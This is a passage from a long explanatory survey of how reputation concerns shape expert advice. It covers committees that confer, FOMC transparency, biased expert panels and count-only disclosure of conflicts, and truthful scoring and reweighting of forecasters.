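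Catonini and colleagues prove that as the group grows, conferring remains effective against increasingly strong popular opinion. The joint report still conveys only one of two messages, but a large group almost always knows the right answer, so the report conceals little doubt. Experts who report separately remain silent when the strength of popular opinion exceeds 0.65, however many there are. Someone who must choose an arrangement before knowing how strong popular opinion will be therefore has more reason to let the experts confer when there are many of them.

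This advantage assumes that the members' errors are independent and that experts get their evidence without effort. Catonini and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Fehrler and Janas in which handing the decision to a group combines information better but weakens the incentive to collect it, so consulting experts individually is better when evidence takes effort to collect. A compromise is to divide the experts into teams that confer internally but report separately. The evaluator can then see whether the teams agree, but the whole group can resist stronger popular opinion than a small team can.

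### When the truth stays unknown

In these results, the evaluator eventually learns the truth and doesn't need to judge one expert by another's report. If the evaluator never learns which option was right, separate reports lose their advantage in small groups. For example, when popular opinion stands at 0.6 and two experts report separately, an expert with evidence for the unpopular option expects a reputation of 0.468 from reporting it and 0.521 from siding with popular opinion.

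Adding experts can solve this problem, because many honest reports reveal the truth almost as well as seeing the outcome would. In this example, an expert does better by reporting honestly if at least 15 colleagues also do so. On smaller panels, the evaluator has too little information to correct her initial belief, so each expert panders.

Experts who confer have another reason to hide disagreement when outsiders see their decision but not its result. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, study this case in committees whose members care about both a project and their reputations. Competent members see the truth and therefore agree with one another. A public disagreement would show that at least one member is incompetent, so members agree in public even when they disagreed in private.

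The wish to seem in agreement can also distort the decision. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 0.9 or lose 1.1, and each of two members has an even chance of being competent. A competent member's evidence reveals the outcome, while an incompetent member's evidence is no better than a coin toss. The committee should go ahead only if both have favourable evidence. If outsiders expect it to follow this rule, they infer from approval that the members agreed, and raise their estimate of the probability that each is competent from 0.50 to 0.60. Rejection may have followed a disagreement, so it lowers their estimate to 0.45.

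After conflicting evidence, approval therefore adds about 0.145 to each member's reputation but brings an expected loss of 0.1 from the project. If both members value a rise in reputation from zero to one at more than 0.69, they will sometimes approve the project. They cannot do so every time, because approval would no longer be a sign of agreement. The probability of a right decision stays at 75%, since conflicting evidence makes success and failure equally likely, but failures lose more than successes gain.

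Unlike reputational herding, which favours the popular choice, the bias here favours the unconventional one. Visser and Swank find that this bias can disappear in a larger committee. If the committee has an odd number of members and should approve whenever most of the evidence is favourable, approval and rejection imply the same average level of agreement. Neither decision is then better for the members' reputations, so they follow the evidence. Members of a committee of any size still have a reason to hide their disagreements from outsiders.

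Visser and Swank also find that the members who care most about their reputations may exaggerate favourable evidence to their colleagues, who learn to discount it. A committee may therefore look unanimous to outsiders even though its members did not share their evidence truthfully with each other. A financial interest in the decision could also lead members to exaggerate, but the wish to look competent is enough.

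### Experts who know how good they are

Catonini and colleagues contrast their results with a 2007 model by Gilat Levy, in which experts who know their own ability may vote against popular opinion even when it is more likely to be right. Levy asks whether secret votes would reduce this behaviour.

To see the temptation, suppose each expert in the running example knows whether their own accuracy is 0.8 or 0.5. With popular opinion at 0.7, high-ability experts should follow their own evidence, while low-ability experts have no useful evidence and should follow popular opinion. If they all did so, only high-ability experts would vote for the unpopular option. Such a vote would prove high ability even if it turned out to be wrong, so low-ability experts would start to cast it too. A secret vote removes this opportunity to impress because outsiders cannot tell who voted for which option.

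### Secret and public committees in the laboratory

Fehrler and Hughes tested committees whose members know their own ability and can talk before they vote. In Zurich, 132 students played 20 rounds in changing groups of two voters and one observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, and each colour was equally likely. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed, which meant seeing the jar's true colour. Other voters saw a clue that was right 55% of the time. The group's decision was blue unless both voters chose red.

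The voters first exchanged messages about the colour they had seen, then chatted for 90 seconds and voted. Afterwards, the observer learned the jar's colour and estimated how likely it was that each voter had been well informed. Voters earned more when this estimate was higher, and the observer earned more when it was accurate. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. Under mild transparency, the observer also saw the individual votes, and under full transparency, the observer saw the messages and chat too.

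| What the experiment measured | Secrecy | Mild transparency | Full transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when the jar was blue | 28.3% | 15.5% | 15.8% |
| Wrong decisions when the jar was red | 25.8% | 46.1% | 50.7% |
| Wrong decisions overall | 27.0% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Voters who told their partner how well informed they were | 91.5% | 89.0% | 49.5% |

Almost everyone who described their own ability under secrecy told the truth, but about half of those who claimed to be well informed under full transparency were lying. This made it harder for poorly informed voters to know when to defer. These voters always changed their vote under secrecy when a partner with the opposite clue claimed to be well informed, but they did so only about 47% of the time under full transparency, partly because changing their vote would reveal their ignorance to the observer.

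Transparency made decisions worse when the jar was red and better when it was blue, because voters who stuck to their clues found it hard to agree on red. Both differences between secrecy and full transparency are statistically significant, but the overall difference of six percentage points is not, at only about 1.3 times its standard error. Someone who mainly feared abandoning the default by mistake could even prefer transparency.

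Under mild transparency, 19% of well-informed voters lied to their partners about the colour they had seen. This was a surprise, because the paper's model allowed private discussion to work as well with public votes as with secret ones. The observer could see who had voted correctly, so voters could stand out by misleading their partners. Keeping a discussion private may therefore do little good if the votes are public. Every committee had two voters, so the experiment cannot show whether the problem is better or worse in larger committees.

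### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

A change in how much the public could see of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, offers a test with much higher stakes. The committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help prepare the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that staff had first transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish all the transcripts, including those of future meetings after a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

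*Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses the transcripts to compare what members said before and after they knew the public would read their words. Meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members cited more numbers. But the economy also changed over these years, which could have altered the discussions by itself, so the study compares the change among less experienced members with the change among their senior colleagues in the same meetings. Newer members have less established reputations and so more reason to care how they look.

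A computer program sorted the members' words into topics, and the researchers analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, newer members used more numbers and covered a wider range of topics than before, relative to senior colleagues. Hansen and colleagues read this as a sign of better preparation. In the less scripted policy discussion that followed, newer members interrupted less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity.

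Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what other members, especially Greenspan, later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

This evidence concerns the committee's discussion, not whether it set better interest rates. A member can lead colleagues to a new topic without bringing them closer to the right decision, and the comparison can miss changes that affected new and senior members equally. The study also varies the visibility of the discussion, not the size of the committee, so it cannot show how adding members would change the balance between preparation and conformity. It does show a benefit of visibility that is missing from the models of Catonini and colleagues and of Visser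 and Swank, in which experts receive their evidence without effort.

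## Expert panels with conflicts of interest

Experts often have a stake in the answer as well as a reputation to protect. A physician on a drug committee may have consulted for the manufacturer, and an analyst may work for a bank that has bet on one outcome. A second such expert can make the first more or less honest, depending on whether outsiders can tell who contributed what. *The Roles of Reputation and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts* (Bourjade and Jullien, 2011) presents a model with both effects.

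The experts can hide evidence but cannot invent it. The decision-maker keeps the status quo unless someone produces evidence against it, so experts who prefer the status quo are tempted to say they found nothing. Saying so hurts their reputation somewhat, because able experts find evidence more often.

Suppose high-ability experts find the evidence 80% of the time and low-ability experts 40%, and the two types are equally common. If outsiders expect honesty, producing the evidence raises an expert's reputation from 0.5 to 0.667, and reporting nothing lowers it to 0.25. A lone expert who hides the evidence thus ends up with a reputation 0.417 lower than if they had produced it. Let a rise in reputation from zero to one be worth 1 to the expert. The expert will hide the evidence only if the value they place on keeping the status quo, minus any concern about the harm to others, is more than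 0.417.

An honest colleague added to the panel finds the same evidence 60% of the time on average. If outsiders see each expert's contribution, an expert who hides the evidence still loses 0.417 but preserves the status quo only 40% of the time. Hiding is now worthwhile only if the status quo is worth more than 0.417/0.4 = 1.04 to that expert.

If outsiders learn only that one of the two produced the evidence, they divide the credit. Each expert's reputation then rises to only 0.548, so an expert who hides the evidence gives up 0.298 in reputation. Hiding causes this loss, and saves the status quo, only if the colleague found nothing. The 40% chance of that therefore cancels out, and the expert hides the evidence whenever the status quo is worth more than 0.298. Evidence that a lone expert would have revealed may therefore stay hidden, and Bourjade and Jullien show that the second expert's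 value can even be negative. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (2023) similarly finds that teams that decide together which results to publish often withhold some, because an observer cannot blame the silence on any one member.

Gibbs's legislators were tempted to pander because they cared about their reputations, so sharing responsibility made them more honest. Here the same concern keeps experts from serving their own interests, so sharing credit makes them less honest.

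### Naming an expert's bias

Telling outsiders how biased an expert is can also weaken this restraint. If they know that an expert strongly prefers the status quo, they expect that expert to hide unfavourable evidence, so they treat silence as weaker evidence of low ability. When they don't know each expert's bias, silence damages every expert's reputation equally. Bourjade and Jullien find that hiding the biases makes some strongly biased experts more candid and some weakly biased ones less so, and the overall effect depends on how common each kind is. Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, study a single biased expert and find that in many cases both the expert and the decision-maker are better off if the bias stays hidden.

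Laboratory experiments also suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can lead advisors to exaggerate more, while listeners discount the advice too little. Advisors in that study had no reputation to protect, so *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) had clients rate their advisors and use earlier ratings to choose among them. The advisors estimated the value of the coins in two jars and earned a bonus if the client chose jar A.

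When clients didn't know about the bonus, advisors showed no bias towards jar A. When clients did know, advisors valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it carried the bonus. The evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.10) once the analysis allows for repeated estimates by the same advisor. Clients gave similar ratings in both conditions, so actual leniency by clients does not explain the exaggeration. Deck and Tracy suggest that disclosure gave advisors a "moral license" to favour themselves.

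### Publishing a count instead of names

In the preprint *Anonymous Accountability*, Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) propose telling outsiders how many experts lean each way but not which ones. In their model, N named experts report on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely to be right. Each expert has private evidence and a lean towards one answer, for example because of a financial tie. Experts whose evidence agrees with their lean report that answer. The others either follow their lean or report what their evidence supports, which has a personal downside that varies in size from expert to expert. An expert in this position follows the evidence with probability x.

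An auditor knows everyone's lean and announces a disclosure policy in advance. After the experts file their reports, the auditor keeps the leans secret, publishes them by name, or publishes only the count. The evaluator then decides. Outsiders later learn the truth and update each expert's reputation for ability.

The same reports can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many experts lean each way. Suppose the evidence is right 70% of the time, x is 0.5, and two of three experts report yes. If two of the three lean towards yes, the probability that yes is right is 0.57. If all three lean towards no, it is 0.81, because two of them must have reported against their leaning.

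Once the evaluator knows how many experts lean each way, learning which expert has which lean adds no information about the truth. If two experts with opposite leans gave opposite reports, either both followed their leans or both defied them. In each case the reports are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, so they cancel out, and exchanging the two leans changes nothing. Exchanging leans also makes no difference if the two experts gave the same report. Such exchanges can turn any assignment of leans that fits the count into any other, so all of these assignments support the same conclusion.

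Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that this holds for panels of any size, even if most members lean the same way, as long as all experts go against their leans at the same rate. But the result applies only to learning the correct answer to the question. An evaluator who wants to know which experts are able would still learn more from the names.

### The 4, the 1 and the 5

For an expert whose evidence conflicts with their lean, the reputational return from defying the lean is the difference between the reputation they can expect from doing so and from following it. When almost nobody defies a lean, this return is proportional to x. It is convenient to measure it in units of

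x × d × (share of high-ability experts) × (share of low-ability experts) × (gap between their accuracies).

Here d is 2q − 1, where q is the average accuracy of signals. So d is the probability that a signal is right minus the probability that it is wrong. If abilities of 0.8 and 0.6 are equally common, q is 0.7, d is 0.4 and one unit is 0.02x.

| Leans | Expected change from defying the lean | Expected change from following it | Return |
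|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Published by name | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Published as a count, large panel | +3 | −2 | 5 |

When leans are secret, outsiders can judge a report only by whether it was right. A right report suggests ability because the expert may have leaned the right way and had no misleading evidence, or leaned the wrong way and followed good evidence. Each possibility adds one unit on average for an expert who follows the evidence, after allowing for the chance that the evidence is wrong. An expert who follows the lean loses the same two units, because the lean is wrong whenever the conflicting evidence is right.

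When outsiders know which way an expert leans, a report against that lean reveals exactly what the evidence was. In the example, the expert's reputation then rises from 0.5 to 0.571 if the evidence was right and falls to 0.333 if it was wrong. The evidence is right 70% of the time, so the expected reputation is still 0.5. An expert who follows the lean has the conflict of interest as an excuse and loses only one unit, because outsiders know that almost any expert with that lean would have given the same report.

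Because outsiders see the count, experts no longer have this excuse, and an expert who follows the lean again loses two units. If an expert who leans towards no reports yes, there is one more yes report than there are experts who lean towards yes. Outsiders then know that someone defied a lean, but they can only spread the credit or blame among everyone who reported yes. By itself, this credit or blame is a fair gamble for the expert, as it is when outsiders know who gave each report.

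Occasionally, however, a colleague has also gone against a lean. The colleague's evidence is usually right, so it tends to double the surplus when the expert is right and cancel it when the expert is wrong. The expert then gets more credit for a right report than blame for a wrong one, which is worth two units. The possibility that the expert leaned the right way adds a third unit, as it does when leans are secret.

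This extra credit depends on having other experts on the panel. With only one expert, the count reveals that expert's lean, and the return is 1. The return rises to 2.3 with three experts and 3.1 with five, but it exceeds the return of 4 under secrecy only when there are at least ten. For a committee of 13, about the FDA's average, it is 4.2.

### A few defiant reports in a panel of any size

Experts defy their leans when these returns exceed the costs of doing so. Suppose the costs are spread evenly across experts between zero and some maximum. If outsiders expect a small rate of defiance x, the return under secrecy leads a fraction κx of experts with conflicting evidence to defy their leans. Here κ measures career stakes relative to the cost of defiance. In the example, κ is 0.08 times the value of a rise in reputation from zero to one, divided by the highest cost.

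The corresponding fraction is κx/4 when the auditor publishes names and 5κx/4 when the auditor publishes the count for a large panel. If κ is between 4/5 and 1, rare defiance dies out under secrecy or when the auditor publishes names, but it grows when the auditor publishes the count.

The number of defiant reports stops growing while it is still small. The extra credit for a defiant report depends on its standing out against the published count, so the count's advantage over secrecy falls from 5/4 towards 1 as defiant reports become more numerous. This fall depends on their number, not their share of all reports. Lukyanov and Salakhov find that when κ is just above 4/5, there is an equilibrium in which the expected number of defiant reports approaches a fixed level as the panel grows, so a million experts would produce about as many as a thousand.

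The evaluator can still learn from the experts' reports by choosing yes if there are more yes reports than yes leans, choosing no if there are fewer, and tossing a coin if the numbers are equal. If a large panel produces an average of two reports that go against the expert's lean, and q is 0.7, this rule is right about 70% of the time. That is as often as one honest expert, no matter how many others follow their leans.

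Under secrecy, the evaluator doesn't know how many yes reports to expect from leans alone. Among 10,000 experts, the number who lean towards yes typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so she can barely detect one or two additional yes reports. If both panels averaged two defiant reports, her accuracy would be about 56% with a panel of 100 but only 50.6% with a panel of 10,000.

### How often the count would help

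Lukyanov and Salakhov prove that only the count supports informative reports when

4/5 < κ < 1 − d²

and the panel is large enough. Above the upper limit, experts may also defy their leans under secrecy or when the auditor publishes names.

This range can be very narrow. If half the experts have an ability of 0.8 and half have 0.6, κ must lie between 0.80 and 0.84. An expert's greatest possible loss from defying a lean must then be between 9.5% and 10% of the value the expert places on a rise in reputation from zero to one. The range is wider for less accurate experts, with an upper end of 0.96 when average accuracy is 0.6, and it disappears once average accuracy exceeds about 0.72.

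Even within the range, the benefit may be small. In the example with κ = 0.82, the theorem guarantees informative reports only in panels of at least 82 experts. In a very large panel, the average number of defiant reports would be about 0.26, so more than three quarters of panels would have none. With such a panel, the evaluator would be right about 55% of the time. She would do much better with one expert who has no stake in the answer, who would be right 70% of the time.

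The experts may never defy their leans, because it is also an equilibrium under the count for all of them to stay silent about conflicting evidence. Lukyanov and Salakhov argue that this silent equilibrium is fragile. If each expert had a tiny chance of being forced to follow the evidence, every equilibrium of the kind they study would be informative under the count, while reports under secrecy or names would remain almost uninformative. This does not show that real experts would reach the informative equilibrium.

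The result also assumes that experts do not know their own ability, all report at once without seeing the count, and do not care what the evaluator decides. Their leans must be independent and equally likely to favour either answer. Some experts must also lose almost nothing by defying their leans, because the reputational gain from doing so shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If every expert lost at least some small fixed amount this way, the few defiant reports would disappear from a large enough panel.

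The model depends less on whether the truth is learned later. If nobody ever learns it, the return near universal silence falls from 4 to 0 under secrecy and from 1 to 0 when the auditor publishes names, but only from 5 to 3 under the count in a large panel. Outsiders can still use the count to check the reports against one another. Lukyanov and Salakhov do not show that this check is enough to sustain an informative equilibrium.

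Publishing only the count also makes it harder to decide which experts to keep. If a panel of 1,000 has one more correct report than its leans would produce, about 500 experts share the credit, and each one's reputation rises by roughly 0.0001. Publishing the name of the expert who defied their lean would have raised that expert's reputation by 0.07. An evaluator could select better by secretly consulting the names when reappointing experts, but experts who expected this would again have an excuse to follow their leans.

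Finally, the auditor must know which way the advisors lean, while the public does not. AP's *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026) reports that more than half a dozen panel members run clinics, pharmacies or online businesses specialising in the drugs under review. Some promote the drugs openly, so publishing only a count would not hide which way they lean.

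Other ties may escape the auditor. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined these representatives on FDA committees. HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026) reports that at nearly 40% of about 240 meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies, and that the ties were often undisclosed. Experts must also know beforehand how the auditor will classify their interests. The FDA still needs to make this clearer. *US FDA Should Show Its Work on AdComm Conflict of Interest Decisions* (Silverman, 2026) notes that a report by the US Government Accountability Office urged the agency to publish guidance on how it assesses committee members' conflicts.

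## Forecasters scored and reweighted after every question

A member of a drug committee votes on a limited number of drugs, and nobody may ever learn whether the rejected ones would have worked. People who forecast elections, the weather or company earnings can answer hundreds of questions, and most of the outcomes soon become public. Their evaluator can therefore start with a large pool and adjust each forecaster's influence after every outcome, rather than decide whom to keep on a single date.

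### Multiplicative weights

Suppose n forecasters each state a probability r that an event will happen. A common way to score them is squared-error loss, which is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore has a loss of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Under the multiplicative-weights algorithm, every forecaster starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the evaluator picks one forecaster at random, with probability proportional to weight, and uses that forecast. Once the answer is known, she multiplies every forecaster's weight by

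exp(−η × loss),

where η is a positive number that sets how fast she reacts to errors. With ten forecasters and 1,000 questions, a good choice is η = 0.136. A forecaster who said 80% then loses about 0.5% of their weight if the event happens and 8% if it doesn't. After all 1,000 questions, someone whose average loss was 0.02 higher than the best forecaster's has about 7% of the best forecaster's weight. Nobody is formally dismissed, but poor forecasters end up with almost no influence.

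Let T be the number of questions. The algorithm guarantees that, on average over its random choices,

evaluator's average loss ≤ best forecaster's average loss + √(ln n / 2T).

The proof follows the total weight of the pool, which starts at n. If the best forecaster's total loss is L\*, that forecaster ends with a weight of exp(−ηL\*), so the final total is at least this large. On each question, the total is multiplied by at most exp(−ηℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the evaluator's expected loss on that question. This step uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. If L is the evaluator's total expected loss, then

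exp(−ηL\*) ≤ n × exp(−ηL + η²T/8), and so L − L\* ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln n / T), where it equals √(T ln n / 2). Dividing by T gives the guarantee.

After 1,000 questions, the margin is 0.034 for a pool of ten forecasters and 0.059 for a pool of 1,000, so making the pool a hundred times larger less than doubles the margin. To reduce the margin to 0.05, the evaluator needs about 460 questions with ten forecasters and 1,380 questions with 1,000 forecasters.

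Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this guarantee holds for any sequence of answers, even when forecasters make correlated errors or are usually wrong. But it ensures only that the evaluator will do nearly as well as the best single forecaster. When independent advisors are all right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right more often than any one of them, but following one advisor at a time brings no improvement. The guaranteed benefit of a larger pool is the chance that it contains a better forecaster, though the evaluator then needs a longer search to find them.

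### Lucky records

Many evaluators simply choose whoever has the best record. In a large pool, that record may be due to luck. Someone who guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions gets at least 15 right with probability 0.021. Among 50 independent guessers, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵⁰, or about 0.65. These are the chances that at least one guesser gets three quarters of the answers right:

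| Guessers in the pool | 20 questions | 40 questions | 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.001 | below 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.004 |

Suppose a pool has 49 guessers and one skilled forecaster who is right 75% of the time. The skilled forecaster answers at least 15 of 20 questions correctly with probability 0.62, while the guessers together produce an average of 1.01 such records, so a record this good is more likely to belong to a guesser. The same record would be much better evidence of skill if the evaluator had picked that forecaster in advance.

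A longer record solves the problem, and the number of questions needs to grow only with the logarithm of the pool's size. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of n guessers answers at least a share 1/2 + ε of m questions correctly is at most n × exp(−2mε²). Adding (ln 10)/(2ε²) questions offsets each tenfold increase in the pool. That is about 18 questions if the evaluator requires 75% correct answers and about 460 if she requires 55%.

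Probability forecasts are harder to compare, because moderate errors add little to a forecaster's penalty. If every event has a true probability of one half, a perfect forecaster always says 50% and receives a penalty of 0.25 on each question. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an average penalty only 0.01 higher, but luck moves their penalty on each question up or down by 0.10. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

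*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The best contestants make almost the same forecasts, so they get almost the same score, as if they were one contestant. Less accurate contestants' forecasts are spread more widely around the true probabilities, and a few contestants are lucky enough to err mostly in the direction of what happens.

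Choosing the wrong winner may do little harm here. The 100th contestant's typical error is about ten percentage points, which adds 0.01 to an average loss that would be about 0.17 even with perfect forecasts. The paradox also weakened when Aldous raised everyone's typical error by 15 percentage points. The more accurate contestants were again the most likely to win, though by less than one might expect.

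His model assumes that contestants err independently, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. He also quotes evidence that success in real tournaments partly reflects skill. Researchers put each year's top performers into elite teams and found that these "superforecasters" remained highly accurate over hundreds of later questions.

### Forecasters who want to win

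So far the forecasters have reported what they believe. Squared error gives them a reason to, as long as they care only about their expected loss. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports r expects to lose

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

which is smallest when r = p. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

When there is a prize for first place, forecasters can gain by misreporting their beliefs. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event whose true probability is 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob says 0.9 and Charlie says 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she said 0 or 1 instead, she would win half the time. The winner of a 2017 basketball prediction competition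 run by the data-science company Kaggle admitted skewing his predictions. The temptation is greatest for forecasters just behind the leader with a few questions left, because they need a result that the leader did not predict.

Adding forecasters makes this worse. An honest forecast may well be enough to beat one rival, but among hundreds, somebody is likely to get a lucky score that only an extreme set of forecasts can beat.

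Forecasters who want influence rather than a prize also have a reason to exaggerate. Under multiplicative weights, the report that maximises a forecaster's expected weight after the next question satisfies

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × exp(η(2r − 1)).

A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance would report 81% when η is 0.136 and 90% when η is 1. Forecasters exaggerate because a good result raises their weight by more than an equally bad one lowers it, so they gain by taking risks. The exaggeration is small when the evaluator reweights slowly, as she should with a long series of questions.

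A forecaster who cared about the logarithm of their weight would not exaggerate at all, because that logarithm falls in direct proportion to the loss. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) mentions a similar 1989 finding by Bayarri and DeGroot. In Bayarri and DeGroot's model, experts who compete for weight can be honest only if they value weight logarithmically.

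Ban and colleagues also explain why proper scoring may fail when an expert can speak more than once about the same event. In their example, the outcome is a number x, and the public will see either x + e or x − e, where e is an unknown error. The expert sees one of the same two numbers beforehand, chosen independently, and another afterwards. Anyone who sees both numbers can average them to get x.

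If the expert's first report is honest, the public has a 50% chance of working out x before the expert speaks again. An expert rewarded for improving the public's estimate therefore does better to mislead at first, which preserves a 75% chance of being the one to announce x. This incentive to mislead depends on how the information arrives. In the paper's main model, where the expert receives fresh information each period and the public already knows how good the expert is, honesty is always best.

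### Making honesty the best strategy

In 2018, Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a lottery that removes forecasters' reason to take risks. After each question, the lottery awards one forecaster a point. Everyone has some chance of winning it, and a better score raises that chance in direct proportion. Whoever has the most points at the end wins. Reporting a true belief maximises a forecaster's chance of winning each point, and therefore of finishing first.

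The lottery needs a much longer record because it adds luck. If one of 100 forecasters is perfect and the other 99 are always completely wrong, the perfect one still wins each point only 2% of the time, compared with just under 1% for each of the others. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, with n forecasters, the number of questions the lottery needs grows in proportion to n ln n, while choosing the highest score among honest forecasters needs a number that grows with ln n.

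Suppose an evaluator has 100 forecasters and wants to be 95% sure that the winner's average squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. By the paper's formulas, about 1,500 questions are enough if everyone is honest and the highest score wins. The corresponding guarantee for the lottery requires about 444,000 questions. The 2017 Kaggle competition had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no questions.

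Frongillo and colleagues avoid most of this drawback by tolerating slight dishonesty. They study algorithms that gradually change each forecaster's chance of selection, and show that reporting a forecast too far from one's real belief is then always a mistake, whatever the others report. The required record again grows only with ln n.

Getting forecasters to report exactly what they believe is harder when the evaluator chooses a forecaster on every question and forecasters plan ahead. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first algorithm that makes honesty strictly best for these forecasters, whether they care about being chosen next time, at the end or at any mixture of future dates. The algorithm's average loss still approaches the best forecaster's.

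It works by handing out penalty points. Before each new question, the evaluator goes through all the past ones. For each of them she draws one forecaster at random, who receives a penalty point with probability

1/2 + loss/4.

She then follows whoever has the fewest points. Before the next question she discards the points and draws them again.

A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% has an expected loss of 0.16, and so a 0.54 probability of a penalty if drawn. Claiming certainty instead raises the expected loss to 0.20 and the probability of a penalty to 0.55. Exaggeration has no offsetting benefit, because forecasters cannot gain from a more variable score when they can lose at most one point on each question.

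The evaluator must penalise at most one forecaster per question. If it drew a point for each forecaster separately, all the draws would depend on the same answer. A forecaster could then gain by doing well when rivals do badly, even if this raised their own expected loss. Komiyama and colleagues show that this can give forecasters a reason to report dishonestly, even with only two forecasters and two questions.

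The result also assumes that each forecaster regards different questions as unrelated. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a rival who does badly on the first question will do badly on all the others. The forecaster can then beat the rival only if the rival's first forecast fails, so the forecaster should answer the first question as if that forecast will fail. Economic forecasts made during the same recession could easily be connected in this way.

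Computer scientists define the evaluator's regret as her total loss minus the best forecaster's. The paper proves that with n forecasters and T questions, where T is at least n, expected regret grows no faster than √(Tn) × ln T. If the forecasters are assumed to be honest, the best achievable regret grows as √(T ln n). If we ignore constants and the factor ln T, keeping the average regret per question the same while going from ten forecasters to 1,000 requires three times as many questions when honesty is assumed, but a hundred times as many when the algorithm has to ensure it.

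The difference arises because each question tests only one forecaster. With 1,000 questions, each forecaster is tested about 100 times in a pool of ten but only about once in a pool of 1,000. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful algorithm can do much better, but they have not proved it. Slow reweighting already leaves forecasters little room to exaggerate, so an evaluator with a large pool may reasonably prefer an algorithm that keeps them only approximately honest.

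An evaluator who can get only one forecast per question learns even more slowly, and regret grows roughly as T²ᐟ³n¹ᐟ³. Adding one forecast per question from a randomly chosen member of the pool is enough to restore the growth rate of √(Tn), apart from the logarithmic factor, so a second advisor greatly helps the evaluator learn whom to trust.

Sometimes the evaluator sees only the result of the option she adopts. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2022) studies experts who vote on software updates for a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single body controls. The update with the most weighted approval is installed and turns out to be good or bad. If experts earn one unit for judging the installed update correctly and lose one for approving a bad update, an expert whose vote won't change the result should approve an update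 only if it is at least two thirds likely to be good.

Changing the penalties changes the cutoff, so the designers can choose how cautious the experts should be. Experts may also profit personally from a particular update. Amanatidis and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions about the weights, honest voting is still approximately an equilibrium when the system adjusts the weights after every vote.

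### Spoiling the comparison with a weaker rival

Clients often compare experts, for instance when they rank stock analysts. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that such comparisons make no difference to equally reputable experts when the truth always becomes known. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, drop both conditions and find that the stronger of two experts may contradict her own evidence.

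In the model, top experts always know which of two equally likely options is right, and ordinary ones have evidence that is right with some fixed probability, here 0.75. The evaluator initially thinks that the stronger expert is a top one with probability 0.8 and the weaker with probability 0.4. Each wants a large share of their combined reputation. If the evaluator expects honest reports and doesn't learn the truth, she draws these conclusions:

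| Reports | Stronger expert's reputation | Weaker expert's reputation | Stronger expert's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Disagree | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.86 |

A disagreement damages both experts, but the evaluator mostly blames the weaker one, so the stronger expert gains from disagreeing. If she is in fact an ordinary expert, the weaker expert's report will match her evidence 67.5% of the time, so she is most likely to disagree by reporting the opposite of what she sees.

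This is risky if the evaluator may learn the truth, because a wrong report proves that she is not a top expert. In the example, she is honest if the evaluator learns the truth at least 18% of the time. Better evidence strengthens the temptation, because it helps her predict what the other expert will say. If ordinary experts' evidence were right 90% of the time, the threshold would rise to 21%.

Below the threshold, the stronger expert sometimes contradicts her evidence, and one with an even higher reputation may always do so. The weaker expert always reports honestly, for fear that the stronger one actually knows the answer. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez note that honest reporting is an equilibrium if the expert with the higher reputation takes the whole prize, because a wider lead then brings no extra reward.

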